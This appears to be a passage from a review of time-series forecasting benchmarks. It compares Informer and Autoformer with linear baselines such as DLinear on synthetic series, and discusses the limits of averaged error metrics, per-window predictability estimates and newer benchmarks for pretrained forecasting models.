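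Informer beats two classical models in *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025). Informer's MAE was 0.298 across 58 series from an anomaly-detection benchmark, about half that of seasonal ARIMA (0.612) and of Holt-Winters, a form of exponential smoothing (0.634). An LSTM network did better still, at 0.245. The comparison includes neither a direct linear model nor a last-value forecast, so it does not test the 2022 result.

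Researchers still train Autoformer alongside linear models. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) trains it, NLinear and two newer models on the ETT, Traffic and Weather data. All four get a 96-step window, the length that put linear models at a disadvantage in earlier comparisons.

### Artificial series with known answers

With real data, we can't know how good the best possible forecast would be. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SynTSBench*, therefore generated series from known formulas and compared 15 trained models, including Autoformer and DLinear but not Informer. The input window was always 96 steps. The table shows some of the MSE scores, which for the periodic series are averages over horizons from 24 to 192 steps.

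| Series | Horizon | Autoformer | DLinear | Reference forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave, frequency 0.05 | 24–192 | 0.011 | below 0.001 | 0 (exact) |
| Sine wave, frequency 0.005 | 24–192 | 0.645 | below 0.001 | 0 (exact) |
| Sum of ten sine waves | 24–192 | 0.772 | below 0.001 | 0 (exact) |
| Dependence on values 50 steps back | 10 | 2.008 | 1.040 | 1.007 (ARIMA) |
| Random walk | 10 | 25.95 | 11.24 | 5.38 (Repeat) |
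| Second channel copies the first after 48 steps | 96 | 0.915 | 1.003 | 0.727 (optimum) |
| Nonlinear link between channels | 96 | 0.933 | 0.987 | 0.714 (optimum) |

DLinear had the lower error on all ten periodic series and on ten of the eleven trends. The exception was a logistic curve, which rises and then levels off.

The window length may explain much of why Autoformer, which was designed to find cycles, failed on sine waves. If frequency means cycles per step, the faster wave repeats every 20 steps, so the window holds almost five cycles. The slower one repeats every 200 steps, so the window holds less than half a cycle and Auto-Correlation has no earlier cycle to align. A linear layer doesn't need a whole cycle, because it can continue a pure sine wave from two past values and a sum of ten sine waves from 20.

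On the series whose values depend on those 50 steps earlier, Autoformer did slightly worse than a forecast of the mean, which scored 1.977. On two standard autoregressive series with moving-average noise, its score was within 2 per cent of the mean forecast's. In these tests, Autoformer evidently learned almost nothing useful about how values depend on earlier ones.

On the random walk, Repeat scored close to its theoretical average error of 5.5 for steps of variance 1. Autoformer's decoder starts its trend from the mean of the whole input window. Forecasting that mean would add 31.5 to the theoretical error, for a total of 37. Autoformer scored 26, which is better than that starting point but still almost five times Repeat's error.

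The last two rows are the best evidence for a type of data on which Autoformer beats a linear model. Autoformer had a lower MSE than DLinear in six of eight tests with linked channels. In the copying test, the first channel is pure noise, which no model can predict, and the second repeats it 48 steps later. The first channel therefore already contains the next 48 values of the second, so a perfect model makes no error on half of the second channel's 96 steps. With a variance of 1, the best average MSE is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, close to the listed optimum of 0.727.

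DLinear scores about 1 because it forecasts each channel from its own past. Autoformer combines the channels and achieves about a third of the possible improvement, while TimesNet and TSMixer, neither of which uses attention, achieve about 90 per cent. A linear layer with access to both channels could also copy the right values, so the copying test exposes a weakness of forecasting channels separately rather than of linear models.

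### What an average error hides

In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) object to judging forecasts only by averaged MSE and MAE. Someone planning power supply may care more about the direction of a trend or the timing of a change than about every fluctuation. They propose also checking whether a forecast preserves trends and seasonal patterns, and whether it helps with the decision at hand.

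A single faulty reading can give an odd forecast the lower MSE. Suppose the next four values are 0, 0, 0 and 8, where the 8 is a faulty reading. A forecast of 0 throughout is right three times and has an MSE of 16, while a forecast of 2 throughout is wrong every time but has an MSE of 12. The first forecast has the lower MAE, 2 against 3.

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto plotted the best, most typical and worst forecasts on ETTm2 for Informer, Autoformer, DLinear and two other models to show how much information is lost in an average. The quality of a single model's forecasts varied greatly from window to window, which supports their call to report more than an average. But they give no scores on an alternative measure, so it remains unclear whether either Transformer would rank above DLinear on such a measure.

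The scale of measurement can also change a ranking. Researchers usually standardise each channel before computing MSE and MAE, so channels with large values don't dominate the published scores, contrary to Saqur and colleagues' objection. But standardising reverses a ranking in one of Shao and colleagues' tables. Crossformer has a lower MAE than Autoformer on standardised ETTh1 data (0.456 against 0.483) but a higher MAE in the original units (1.83 against 1.74). The table has no linear model, but it shows that a modest lead on standardised data may not carry over to the quantities a user cares about.

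Another difficulty is that some test windows are much harder than others. Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Ranking*, a paper presented at ICML in 2026, estimate the difficulty of each window separately. Their method works as follows:

1. It splits the past x and the future y into waves of different frequencies, after subtracting the mean of each.
2. For each frequency f, it computes the squared coherence γ²(f), a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the future's variation at that frequency is linearly related to the past.
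3. It adds up the unexplained variation and the squared difference between the two means:

   reference error = (ȳ − x̄)² + Σ S(f) [1 − γ²(f)],

   where S(f) is the future's variation at frequency f.
4. It computes predictability as 1 minus the reference error divided by the variance of the future, with a minimum of 0.

For example, suppose the future has a variance of 1, with 0.8 at a slow frequency and 0.2 at a fast one. If the coherence is 0.9 for the slow frequency and 0 for the fast one, the unexplained variation is 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28. If the means also differ by 0.2, the reference error is 0.28 + 0.2² = 0.32 and the predictability is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68.

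Feng and colleagues kept the last test batch and compared this estimate with the errors of DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimesNet. The correlation between the estimate and a model's errors was typically around 0.8 or higher. It was lowest, at 0.44, for DLinear on ETTh2 at 720 steps, where DLinear's MSE was 0.740 and PatchTST's was 0.406. The weak correlation suggests that DLinear's large errors there came more from the model than from the difficulty of the data.

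On ETTh1 at 96 steps, the five models had almost the same average MSE, between 0.381 and 0.391. When the windows were sorted by predictability, DLinear was competitive or better on predictable windows, and nonlinear models such as TimesNet were better on hard ones. The ranking of two such models can therefore depend on how many hard windows the test period contains.

The reference error is a useful guide to difficulty, but not a strict limit on accuracy. Feng and colleagues call it a lower bound for a certain class of linear forecasts, yet DLinear, a linear model, has an MSE of 0.372 on ETTm1 at 336 steps, below the reference error of 0.513. Calculating the reference error also requires the future values, so it can be used to sort test results but can't help a forecaster identify hard windows in advance. Informer and Autoformer were not among the five models, and no similar breakdown shows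 whether they do relatively well on hard windows.

### GIFT-Eval and TIME

Newer benchmarks use much more varied data, largely to test how well pretrained models forecast series they were not trained on. GIFT-Eval, released in 2024, therefore has separate data for pretraining and testing, as *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters* (2025) explains. Saqur and colleagues recommend GIFT-Eval for its fixed public data splits and its leaderboard.

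*It's TIME* (2026) introduces a benchmark with 50 datasets and 98 forecasting tasks, designed around practical needs. The datasets are new, to avoid testing models on data they saw in pretraining. The benchmark also describes each series by features such as trend and seasonality, so that users can compare models on one type of series. This addresses the complaint that the nine standard datasets cover too few patterns. All 12 models in the first evaluation are pretrained, so the evaluation excludes the original Informer and Autoformer, which their designers trained on one dataset at a time.

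Recent comparisons of pretrained models usually include the simple baselines that the 2021 papers lacked. *Baguan-TS* (2026) gives scores for Chronos-Bolt and Moirai-2.0, two pretrained Transformers, on three datasets, including an hourly version of the standard Weather data. The table shows the MASE.

| Forecaster | bizitobs_l2c, every 5 minutes | Jena weather, hourly | M_DENSE, daily |
|---|---|---|---|
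| Moirai-2.0 | 0.404 | 0.451 | 0.888 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.800 | 0.454 | 0.925 |
| Combination of statistical models | 0.807 | 0.466 | 1.051 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.916 | 0.509 | 1.169 |
| Repeat | 0.758 | 0.538 | 1.729 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.067 | 0.740 | 1.350 |

Moirai-2.0 beats every baseline on all three datasets. Chronos-Bolt loses to Repeat on the first dataset and beats the combination of statistical models by only 3 per cent on the weather data. Repeat beats the seasonal naive forecast on two of the three datasets, so a benchmark with only one of these baselines could make a new model look better than it is.

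Such results show that attention-based forecasters can beat naive and statistical baselines. But these models also learned from many other series, so the results don't show that attention is the reason, and they are weak evidence about a Transformer trained on a single dataset. A pretrained model's high rank therefore doesn't show that Informer or Autoformer beats simple baselines. Nor do the losses of Informer and Autoformer to linear models show that a pretrained model will lose.

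Pooling many datasets into one score can also hide where a model does well or badly. Saqur and colleagues illustrate this with an invented contest in running, cricket, football and chess, in which one of them beats Usain Bolt, Lionel Messi and Magnus Carlsen on a weighted average. *Time-Series Foundation Models Require Explicit Domain-Level Benchmarks* (2026) tested seven pretrained models on 72 datasets from six fields, including healthcare, finance and energy. It found that performance varied substantially between fields, so a hospital or a bank can't rely on an overall rank.

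Pretrained models may also depend on repeating patterns. Wang (2026), in *Noise Titration*, tested Chronos and TimesFM models on simulated systems with a 336-step window. On the chaotic Lorenz system, the best of them had an MSE of 54.9 at 64 steps, compared with 1.34 for Wang's own model, Fern. On a simulated seasonal series, TimesFM scored 0.056 and Fern 0.063. Wang attributes these results to "context parroting", in which a model finds a similar stretch in its input and repeats what followed. The comparison favours Fern because it learned from the simulated systems, while the pretrained models forecast them without further training. It also lacks a seasonal naive forecast, which would have shown how much the pretrained models improve on simple copying on the seasonal series.
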